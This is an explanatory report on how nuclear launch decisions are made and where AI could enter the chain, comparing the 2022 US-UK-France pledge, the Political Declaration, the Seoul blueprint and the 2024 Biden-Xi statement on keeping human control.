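# Human control over nuclear launch decisions: what rival governments have agreed, and whether it can extend to other uses of AI

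## How a nuclear launch is decided and where AI could enter

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement has no legal force and does not define what counts as the decision. A launch order follows work by sensors, radar crews, duty officers, generals and advisers, and artificial intelligence (AI) could take over part of that work at almost every stage. A government could leave the final decision to a person and still let software supply nearly all the information that person has.

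Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes only the first five (the P5) as nuclear-weapon states, and its other members promise not to acquire the weapons. The members meet about every five years to review the treaty. All of the P5, as well as India and Pakistan, have made statements in favor of human control, but there is no agreed definition of how AI may be used in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

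The American procedure is the best documented, though much of it remains secret. Officials use the term nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that NC3 consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule that order.

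*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, divides any nuclear launch decision into three phases: assessing the situation, developing courses of action, and directing the force. AI raises different problems in each phase.

### Detection and assessment

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) draws on official documents and interviews with former officials to reconstruct what would happen if Russia fired long-range missiles at the United States. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the Pentagon's command center. About ten minutes after launch, depending on the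 launch site, radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland can track the missiles. The military wants both kinds of evidence because heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to affect both. Warning crews then tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real.

More computing power has the most obvious appeal in detecting and assessing a missile attack. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes software that could merge satellite and radar data with other intelligence, compare a heat signature with those of earlier launches from the same place, and tell warheads from decoys. It could also estimate where a hypersonic glider is heading, which is hard to do by simple projection because the glider can change course. Most of these uses were hypothetical in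 2021, although the paper cites a report that NORAD was already helping to build a data-merging system called Pathfinder.

Machine-learning systems find patterns in past examples, but there are no examples of a large nuclear attack, so engineers have to simulate them. A system that meets a situation its training did not cover can fail suddenly and completely, and a human operator may struggle to notice the error in time.

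A false alarm in November 1979 shows a different weakness. Someone had loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then displayed an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, since a realistic training tape reproduces the data of a real attack. Someone had to check information outside that data to identify the error. A designer could add other sources, such as intelligence on the adversary's forces, but the software would still have to determine which of its inputs were unreliable.

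### Briefing and choice

If the warning looks serious, duty officers open an emergency conference over secure lines and bring in increasingly senior people until they reach the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command explains the options to the president. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) reports that this briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, and that in exercises and real incidents key advisers often failed to join in time and sometimes none did.

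A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a briefcase that holds a "black book" of strike options. Planners prepare the options long in advance, and military lawyers review them. The book used to be a heavy set of war plans. Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it in a hurry, and planners shortened it. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the shorter version to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can choose a prepared option, wait, or ask for a new one. Strategic Command can plan a small new strike fairly quickly, but a crisis would leave no time to plan one with hundreds of weapons.

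AI could provide decision support, meaning software that gathers, filters or interprets information, or proposes options, for the person who decides. It might combine reports into a single picture of the crisis, or simulate both sides of a conflict to estimate how an adversary would respond to each strike. Hruby and Miller consider such tools fairly low-risk and possibly stabilizing, for instance if they show frightened leaders that no massive attack is under way.

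Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, is more worried. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he argues that errors can spread from one system to the next, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they see. A summary that an analyst got from a language model, or an image label from a conventional surveillance program, can end up in a nuclear briefing without any mark of its origin. Hruby and Miller see the same danger but mostly assess one application at a time, while Shanahan is concerned about what happens when many applications feed into each other. His view seems stronger on this point, because a president with a few minutes to decide cannot trace a claim back through several programs.

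It is hard to establish how much of this already happens. Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making, with humans keeping authority. Whether these statements conflict depends on which systems count as part of NC3. Nobody has defined that very clearly, since NC3 has 250 systems and many more are connected to them.

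### Authorization, transmission and execution

Everything up to this point is analysis and advice. Authorization begins when the president states a choice and reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code proves that the speaker is the president, but it does not unlock anything.

The Pentagon's command center then turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. This takes one minute by Knight-Boyle's estimate and a couple of minutes by Blair's. AI could help the message get through by finding a route around damaged links or by detecting intruders in the network. Hruby and Miller think both uses would probably be stabilizing if engineers test them thoroughly, because an adversary would have less hope of stopping orders from reaching the nuclear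 forces. Neither use requires software to influence the order's contents.

Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes. For land-based missiles, five two-officer crews jointly control a squadron of 50, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other three crews refused. They can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives. A submarine launch takes about 15 minutes and requires four officers to take part. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

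Software that issued a valid order, or turned the keys, would replace the people the 2024 pledge is about. Experts disagree about how much protection those people give. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called out of the blue, he would want to know why before going further, and that officers must refuse an illegal order. Blair replies that the order normally goes straight from the Pentagon to the crews, and that a general who tried to cancel it would almost certainly be too late. If Blair is right, human doubt is mostly useful before the order goes out. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress nevertheless stated as policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision.

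### How many minutes a president has

A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. In *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, Lewis subtracts the time American forces need to fire, which he puts at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. Out of a 30-minute flight, that leaves 28 or 18 minutes for both warning and decision.

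Warning takes up much of this time. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. Blair puts it at six minutes or less, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group, calculates two to three at best. All three are rough figures for the same case, in which the president wants to launch the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. They differ mainly in how long they allow for confirming the attack and getting the president on the line.

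The deadline is partly a choice. Submarines at sea would survive an attack on American soil, bombers can take off early, and a president can decide to wait. A president considering the first use of nuclear weapons may face no deadline. Chambers and colleagues stress that time pressure could mean hours or days as well as minutes. They still advise keeping the ability to launch promptly because they think it deters attack. Blair wants to give up both the silo missiles and the practice of launching on warning, because they force a hasty decision that could start a war by mistake.

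This old dispute matters for AI because people who argue for faster machines usually assume the short deadline is fixed. Software that cut two minutes from the assessment would give the president two more minutes to decide. Retiring the silo missiles could free far more time, though the two sides differ widely on how much deterrence would be lost.

### In, on and out of the loop

Governments usually describe human control by where a person sits in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. The standard nuclear example is Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating if an attack cut off the leadership. By most accounts, even Perimeter passes launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, who must act before anything is launched.

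With a human "on the loop", a system acts by itself and a person can only step in to stop it. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that missile detection should work this way because machines are faster. His proposal covered only warning, so a country could adopt it and still truthfully say that it keeps a human "in the loop" for launch.

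When humans are out of the loop, nobody approves the action or is in a position to stop it. No publicly known nuclear force works this way, but the idea has had defenders. Hruby and Miller quote two American military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who recommended an AI-based system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack and direct the forces faster than people could. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says that nobody has ever seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision. That seems too strong, unless one holds that Lowther and McGiffin's proposal leaves the decision with people because they would have chosen the response in advance. Even then, the system would determine when to carry out that response.

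Having a human "in the loop" can also provide less control than it seems to. The same article describes a hypothetical automated chain that starts with raw sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human is in the loop but has only the information the machine provides. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, makes this worse. People do not always defer to machines, and some research finds that they distrust a new system at first and defer to it later. Shanahan expects the bias to be strongest under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, conditions likely in a nuclear alert.

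### Always and never

In his 2017 Senate testimony, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, the political scientist Peter Feaver gave the basic reason someone might want to take people out of the launch sequence. He explained that any nuclear force has to meet two demands. It must always be able to fire on a valid order, even after a devastating surprise attack, or an enemy will be tempted to strike first. It must also never fire by accident or without a valid order. Steps that help with one demand can hurt the other. For example, a coded lock on a warhead stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal crew that has lost contact with whoever holds the code.

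The hardest case for "always" is a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces before they can order retaliation. For decades, the United States prepared for this with pre-delegation, in which the president authorized subordinates in advance to launch if the president could not act. Dwight Eisenhower approved such instructions in 1957. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) reports that up to seven senior commanders held launch authority at some time between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. Pre-delegation is inexpensive and works when communications have failed. But a commander with this authority must also have everything needed to give a launch order, and could therefore issue an unauthorized order that looks genuine to everyone below.

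Until 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson's advisers persuaded him to change them, partly so that commanders could respond to one country without striking the other. Knight-Boyle finds that the last formal pre-delegation of launch authority seems to have ended in 1992, but Feaver and Geers say the public record does not show whether any survives.

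An automated retaliation system delegates the launch decision to a machine in advance. It would retaliate even if a strike had killed or cut off the country's leaders, and it wouldn't depend on people keeping their nerve or following orders. But if its sensors were wrong, nobody's second thoughts could stop the launch. Feaver told the Senate that engineers have for decades been able to build a launch system without people, and that every generation of strategic leaders has thought the idea foolhardy because people, though they bring risks of their own, can also catch mistakes.

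Automation can also help prevent unintended nuclear explosions. American warheads carry devices that block a nuclear explosion unless the weapon has gone through the particular sequence of spin, gravity and altitude changes expected in its intended use. A device that wrongly blocks an explosion produces a dud, whereas a machine with authority to launch could start a nuclear war if it fired by mistake.

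## The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France, and the effort to widen it

The first official promises to keep launch authority away from machines grew out of advice from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to help the United States keep its technological lead. The commission wanted far more AI in the armed forces. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) recounts that in its draft report of January 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade and rejected any treaty banning autonomous weapons. It was more cautious about nuclear weapons. Arms control experts had met its representatives in November 2020 and pressed for human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons, and the commission took up the idea.

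In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* of its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the U.S. government to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted the statement included in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which each administration sets out its nuclear policy, and wanted American diplomats to press Russia and China for the same commitment. The restriction covered only authorization, and a footnote said that AI should help with early warning and with combining data from several sensors, partly to weed out false alarms.

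Britain moved first, promising in the Ministry of Defence's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The ministry clearly expected that AI might enter those systems. It thought AI could encourage escalation at machine speed, but also that better modelling could make miscalculation less likely. It encouraged other nuclear states to make the same commitment.

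The joint promise came a few weeks later, in a working paper for the NPT review conference that opened in New York that August. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on using nuclear weapons. The promise is one of nine points on reducing nuclear risk that the three governments offered as examples of what the conference could endorse. The paper never mentions AI, so the promise applies to any kind of automation, including older systems that follow fixed rules.

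In October the Biden administration made a similar promise national policy in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. The review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" in all cases for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

### How far "informing" reaches

The commission had asked only for a promise about who authorizes a launch. The joint paper also covers "executing" the decision, which includes everything after the president decides, down to the turning of the keys, and "informing" it, which includes what happens before. The point where "informing" begins is much harder to define. If every step from the satellites to the president's briefing is critical to informing the decision, the promise covers almost the entire warning system.

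The United States endorsed the joint paper and the posture review within three months of each other, but the two may differ on General O'Shaughnessy's 2020 proposal to put people "on the loop" in missile detection. The proposal would seem to violate the posture review, which requires a human in the loop for every action critical to informing the president, unless the Pentagon argued that detecting the missiles is not critical. It is less clear whether the proposal would violate the joint paper, because a supervisor who can interrupt a machine arguably has both "control and involvement".

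How much the pledge covers depends on the word "critical". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that states had yet to spell out fully which actions count as critical. A government could decide that a warning officer's judgment is critical but that the software that filters the data before the officer sees it is not. On that reading, the pledge would probably not cover the case that worried Shanahan, in which an analyst's summary comes from a language model.

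The three governments almost certainly did not mean to keep AI out of this work. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, drew on confidential talks among experts from all of the P5 and found that all five states see value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. All five also accept the idea of a human in the loop, though she could not tell how far their interpretations overlap. The pledge's reference to "informing" decisions therefore probably means that someone has to check AI's output, but none of the three governments has said how thoroughly.

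In the joint paper, the three governments also promise to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". In an earlier SIPRI study, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) took the two points together to imply some restraint in adopting AI, as well as backup systems. The connection makes sense, because a person with no time to question a warning has little control. The U.S. Department of Defense wrote that there would be enough time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios, and that the United States does not rely on launching while under attack, although it keeps the ability to do so. Blair's estimate of six minutes or less applies only to such a launch.

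### The five together

On January 3, 2022, seven months before the joint paper, the leaders of the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. That sounds like a much larger commitment than the paper's clause on human control. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the declaration. The three Western governments began their paper by reaffirming the declaration, then accused Russia of "reckless nuclear actions" and called on it to recommit. After that opening, Russia was very unlikely to join the paper, whatever it thought of the clause on human control.

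The January declaration also places fewer demands on a command system than the clause on human control does. A government can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still leave its plans for fighting one unchanged. The clause on human control concerns who does the work inside the system, so a government could in principle break it by buying software that does work the clause assigns to people.

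The P5 do not appear to have ever issued a joint text on AI. They have had a forum for one since their first conference, in London in 2009, and they kept meeting after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026) reproduces a Russian press release about a working-level meeting in Riyadh in February 2024, with Russia in the chair and China due to take over. A month later, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) recommended this forum as the best place to pursue the clause. But a March 2025 survey by Su and colleagues found only three state-led initiatives that directly addressed AI in nuclear forces, and none came from the P5 as a group. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association could still list the five states' commitments only individually or in smaller groups, and it knew of no active talks among the major nuclear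 powers on implementing the principle.

### Taking the clause to other countries

The United States had meanwhile sought support from more countries. In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the State Department unveiled a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines that any country could endorse. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the nuclear clause a "cardinal proposal" of the document. The clause's wording was almost the same as in 2022, except that it called for all "States" to maintain human control.

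According to Depp, no other country publicly signed that version. American officials renegotiated it over the following months and dropped the nuclear clause to win wider support. On November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the new version, as Steene and Jenks (2023) report in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it.

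Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, explained why in remarks reported in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). She said many governments had welcomed the clause, but consultations had shown that the subject needed much more discussion, and Washington did not want it to become a "stumbling block". Breaking Defense took this as a sign of how hard it is to get any consensus on AI and nuclear weapons.

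The objectors' reasons suggest that they weren't rejecting human control itself. Depp reports that many signatories were reluctant to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. According to the later report by Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons worried privately that the emphasis on human control might make human decisions to use the weapons look acceptable. To a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons, a promise that only people will launch them can seem to condone their use.

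The final Declaration still has some bearing on nuclear forces. In the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (AGORA, 2023), states undertake to train users to resist automation bias, to test systems throughout their working lives, and to have safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Steene and Jenks, one of whom helped develop the Declaration at the Pentagon, explain that it covers decision support for leaders at every level and the merging of intelligence data. It has no exemption for nuclear command. The United States, Britain and France all endorsed it, so they accepted general standards for software that could inform a launch decision, even though the specific clause on nuclear weapons was gone.

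On May 2, 2024, State Department official Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western commitment. Analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group, in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, did not think Dean was accusing either country of planning to automate its command system. Alex Brideau thought Russia might withhold an assurance so it could negotiate it alongside other security issues. Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan believed China already agreed on the substance. Chan noted that China's UN ambassador had called in March for "relevant weapon systems" to stay under human control at all times. But Chan thought Beijing might not want to say so explicitly while Washington refused to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

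The clause appeared again that September at a summit on military AI in Seoul, the second in a series that began in The Hague. The summit's "Blueprint for Action" describes human control as "especially crucial" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that 60 of the roughly 100 countries present adopted it. Four of the 60 have nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended but did not endorse it. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) overstates this, since the blueprint is non-binding and bans nothing.

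Many governments accepted in Seoul a sentence that American diplomats had given up on a year earlier, and the reasons are unclear. It may have been easier to accept because the sentence in the blueprint only stresses that human control matters, whereas states that endorsed the Declaration promised to implement each of its measures. It may also have helped that the summits' hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea, have no nuclear weapons of their own.

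Pakistan was the main gain because it is the only nuclear-armed state besides the United States, Britain and France to have accepted wording that expressly covers the information behind a launch decision. The Arms Control Association notes that Pakistan has also urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control over the decision itself. Two months after Seoul, China, a much more important rival, agreed with Biden on a shorter sentence that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

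### What outlasted the Biden administration

Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in carrying out a launch order. The provision does not cover the information the president uses to decide whether to launch, and a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition. But only Congress can repeal it, whereas Donald Trump could have replaced the posture review on his own when he returned to office in January 2025. The Arms Control Association's survey of July 2026 lists no later American statute.

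The Trump administration then renewed the broader promise. In its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, it said a human would remain "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. It left out the 2022 words "all actions critical to". This could widen the promise, since it is no longer limited to critical actions. It could also weaken the promise, since the 2022 version required a person at each critical action, while a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new one. The omission may also have been just an editing change.

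France cited the 2022 commitment in its own report to the same conference. In Britain, the defence minister Lord Coaker was asked in Parliament about AI in nuclear command and repeated that only the prime minister can authorize the use of British nuclear weapons. He declined to give more detail, citing "long-standing policy", according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*. None of the three governments has withdrawn the pledge, although in 2025 all three voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

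### Promising what they already did

Critics can object that the three states gave nothing up. The joint clause opens with "Consistent with long-standing policy", and the commission had asked Washington to affirm an existing policy. Depp argues that talking only to countries that already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm". He was discussing the Political Declaration, but his point applies even more to the joint paper, since its only signatories were three allies. Su and colleagues cite other experts who consider such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and a system of governance to back them.

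The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued that a public statement from Washington could help even if it described nothing new. Its argument relies on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from restraint each have a reason to abandon it. Suppose neither side wants an automated launch system, but each suspects that the other is building one. Each may then build its own for fear of being too slow. A public statement could ease that suspicion by changing how Russia and China expect the United States to behave.

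A weakness of that argument is that nobody can verify the promise. The commission admitted this, and it had dismissed Russian and Chinese commitments on autonomous weapons as probably "empty ones". It could still consistently favor a nuclear pledge, because the United States did not want to automate launch and would lose little if a rival cheated. But an unverifiable pledge can reassure only a rival that is already inclined to believe it. The commission also conceded that a pledge would probably not sway a leader who trusts machines more than officers to carry out a launch order.

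A public promise might also constrain the government that makes it. There is some evidence of this. A new American administration repeated the pledge, and a British minister had to answer for his government's policy in Parliament. An official who wanted to automate part of the launch sequence would now have to explain a reversal, which makes such a change politically harder. But only something like a canceled program would show that the pledge had changed what a government built, and no such case seems to be public.

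The critics are probably right about launch authority, since there is no sign that any of the three governments wanted to give it to a machine. Their objection is weaker for "informing". The existing policy that the commission cited required the president's explicit authorization but did not cover how the president gets information. The 2022 pledge also applies to this part of the system, where AI is most useful to the three governments. How much they gave up depends on which actions they count as critical, and each government can decide that for itself without telling the others.

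## The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

China had endorsed none of the Western texts on human control when Biden met Xi in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They talked for 90 minutes, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Biden had two months left in office. Each government then published a readout, its own summary of the meeting, which the other side has not necessarily agreed to. In its readout, the White House wrote that the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". It added that they had stressed the need to consider the potential risks of military AI in general carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

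Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before. According to the White House transcript of the briefing, he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried more that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces". Reporters asked why China had agreed now, two months after it declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, but noted that the two countries did not have this agreement at the presidents' summit in Woodside, California, a year earlier. He had no assurance that the Trump administration would carry out the agreement.

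### Comparing the readouts

Biden and Xi signed nothing, so the agreement consists of what both governments reported. The main Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), appeared on the morning of November 17. In it, the presidents "stressed" the need for human control, where the White House had written "affirmed", but the rest of the sentence is identical in English. The ministry left out the American readout's sentence on military AI and its mention of the need to address the risks of AI systems and make them safer.

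Less than four hours after the first summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a spokesperson's longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It includes both passages missing from the summary, uses "affirmed" for the nuclear sentence, and lists everything under the "common understandings" reached in Lima. The omission therefore does not show that Beijing accepted the nuclear sentence but refused the broader military one. Beijing may have cared less about the military sentence, or the first summary may just have been shorter.

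The Chinese text in Nanhai Today's *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024) follows the shorter readout. In a literal translation, the presidents agree that the two sides "should maintain" human control. The grammar also allows a slightly different reading, in which the two sides should uphold "the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons". The ministry's English translations support the usual reading, and the difference matters little.

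Officials had probably settled the sentence beforehand, since both governments used the same fourteen words. When a reporter told Sullivan that he had "obviously" negotiated it ahead of time, Sullivan did not dispute this. An opinion article, Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says the negotiation took more than a year.

### From an unofficial dialogue to Lima

American and Chinese experts had been discussing the idea well before the 2024 statement. In July 2019, after a conference session on AI governance at Tsinghua University, people from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a regular dialogue on AI and national security. Diplomats call such talks "track II" because the participants do not represent their governments. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three rounds, held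 in Beijing, Munich and, after the pandemic began, online. Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen is a retired American general who was then president of Brookings.

Participants in the dialogue explained their methods at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). By then they had held eleven rounds. Early on, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these memos were among its most useful products. He argued that if each side believes the other does not understand the dangers, each has a reason to cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind, and the memos made that belief harder to hold.

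The teams also worked through imaginary crises written by war-game specialist Jacquelyn Schneider. The first set already included AI and nuclear use. She wrote the scenarios so that players could not tell which country had suffered the accident. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, recalled that almost everyone kept returning to the need for a human in the loop.

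Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, told the audience that human control of nuclear launch decisions had emerged as an area of agreement, and that he was proud Biden and Xi had endorsed it. He did not say that the presidents got the principle from the dialogue. They could have reached it without the dialogue, since the Western governments had published a similar promise in 2022 and American officials were urging China to match it. The dialogue still shows that well-connected Chinese experts found the principle acceptable before their government said so.

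Agreement among experts often does not change policy. The Chinese scholar Jiang (2026) describes another unofficial US–China project, with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that warned about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, but its points were never adopted as policy.

The official record starts in November 2023. Days before that month's Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post's *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the presidents were about to renounce AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. No such pledge followed. Biden announced only that experts from the two countries would discuss AI risks. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes a New York Times report that the two governments set up no formal talks on AI in nuclear command, and that Sullivan would instead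 keep talking with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. If the negotiation did take more than a year, it had begun by Woodside, so the newspaper's sources may have known of a real proposal but misjudged its chances.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation, and Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House led the American one, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. The Chinese summary, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (State Council, 2024), includes a complaint about American technology restrictions but does not mention nuclear weapons. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*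 (2024), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, recommended human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for future rounds, which suggests that outsiders, at least, did not think the governments had already discussed it in Geneva.

In late August Sullivan and Wang met in Beijing and agreed to hold a second round of talks on AI, as The Phnom Penh Post (2024) reported. The Lima sentence was most likely worked out through their channel, since Biden's aides had named it for this purpose in 2023. This is an inference, and the public accounts don't show who proposed the final wording or what either side removed from it. CEPA, a Washington research institute, published a commentary that took Sullivan's briefing as a sign of much deeper nuclear talks than outsiders had guessed. This may be too generous, because a year of deep discussion would probably have produced more than one sentence.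 GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

### What the sentence covers

To "affirm the need" for something is weaker than to promise it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control. In Lima the two presidents agreed that human control is necessary, but neither said what his government would do about it. Their statement contains no legal obligation, though one could argue that a president who calls human control necessary has implicitly promised to keep it.

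"Maintain" implies that humans already have control. The sentence therefore requires no change from either government, and each is indirectly claiming that humans control its present system. China's claim is more informative because China publishes far less about its nuclear command than the United States does.

Neither government has said what it means by "human control". A leader who personally approves a launch clearly has it. It is less clear whether the term covers a person who supervises an automated system and can intervene, or a leader who set the conditions for an automatic launch years earlier. Official Chinese usage elsewhere is permissive. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes a 2022 Chinese paper on autonomous weapons, which said that acceptable weapons could have "a high degree of autonomy" and still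 be under human control.

The American experts in the track II dialogue chose a much stricter definition. In the glossary that Brookings (2024) published, "meaningful human control" requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, to have enough information to judge whether their action is lawful, and to use a tested weapon they have been trained on. For a nuclear launch, that definition would also cover the warning data and the briefing, because a president with bad information could not meet it. The Chinese experts wrote their own glossaries. One of them, Dong Ting, said the teams wanted to understand why each side defined the term differently, as well as to seek a common definition. Five years of friendly discussion produced separate definitions, so the two governments probably have no shared one either.

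The phrase "the decision to use nuclear weapons" is the narrowest part of the sentence, whereas the 2022 wording also covers the work before and after the decision.

| | Western joint paper, 2022 | Lima, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A promise in a joint document | Matching sentences in separate readouts |
| What people keep | "Human control and involvement" | "Human control" |
| Warning, analysis and advice | Covered where "critical to informing" the decision | Not mentioned |
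| The decision itself | Covered | Covered |
| Sending and carrying out the order | Covered where "critical to executing" the decision | Not mentioned |
| Time for leaders to think | A separate promise of "sufficient time" | Not mentioned |

Under the Lima sentence, software could detect an attack, judge it genuine, recommend a response and, once the leader said yes, send the order and fire the missiles with no crew involved, because a person would still have made the decision. That arrangement would break the 2022 promise on almost any reading of "critical". The Lima sentence doesn't cover lesser nuclear decisions, such as raising the alert level or moving missiles out of their bases, which an adversary could mistake for preparations to attack. It also doesn't specify which human must be in control, so a leader could delegate the decision to a general in advance.

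One advantage of the shorter Lima sentence is that its scope does not depend on an imprecise word like "critical". It is vague about the kind of control but quite clear about which step that control applies to. Like the joint paper of 2022, it does not mention AI, so it also applies to older kinds of automation, although both governments placed it in a passage about AI.

### Why Beijing held back, and why it may have agreed

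China had already endorsed human control of weapon systems. Su and Yuan cite Beijing's 2021 and 2022 position papers on military AI and AI ethics, which say people should always keep that control. But experts told GZERO Media before the Lima meeting that Beijing had avoided saying so officially and directly about AI and nuclear weapons.

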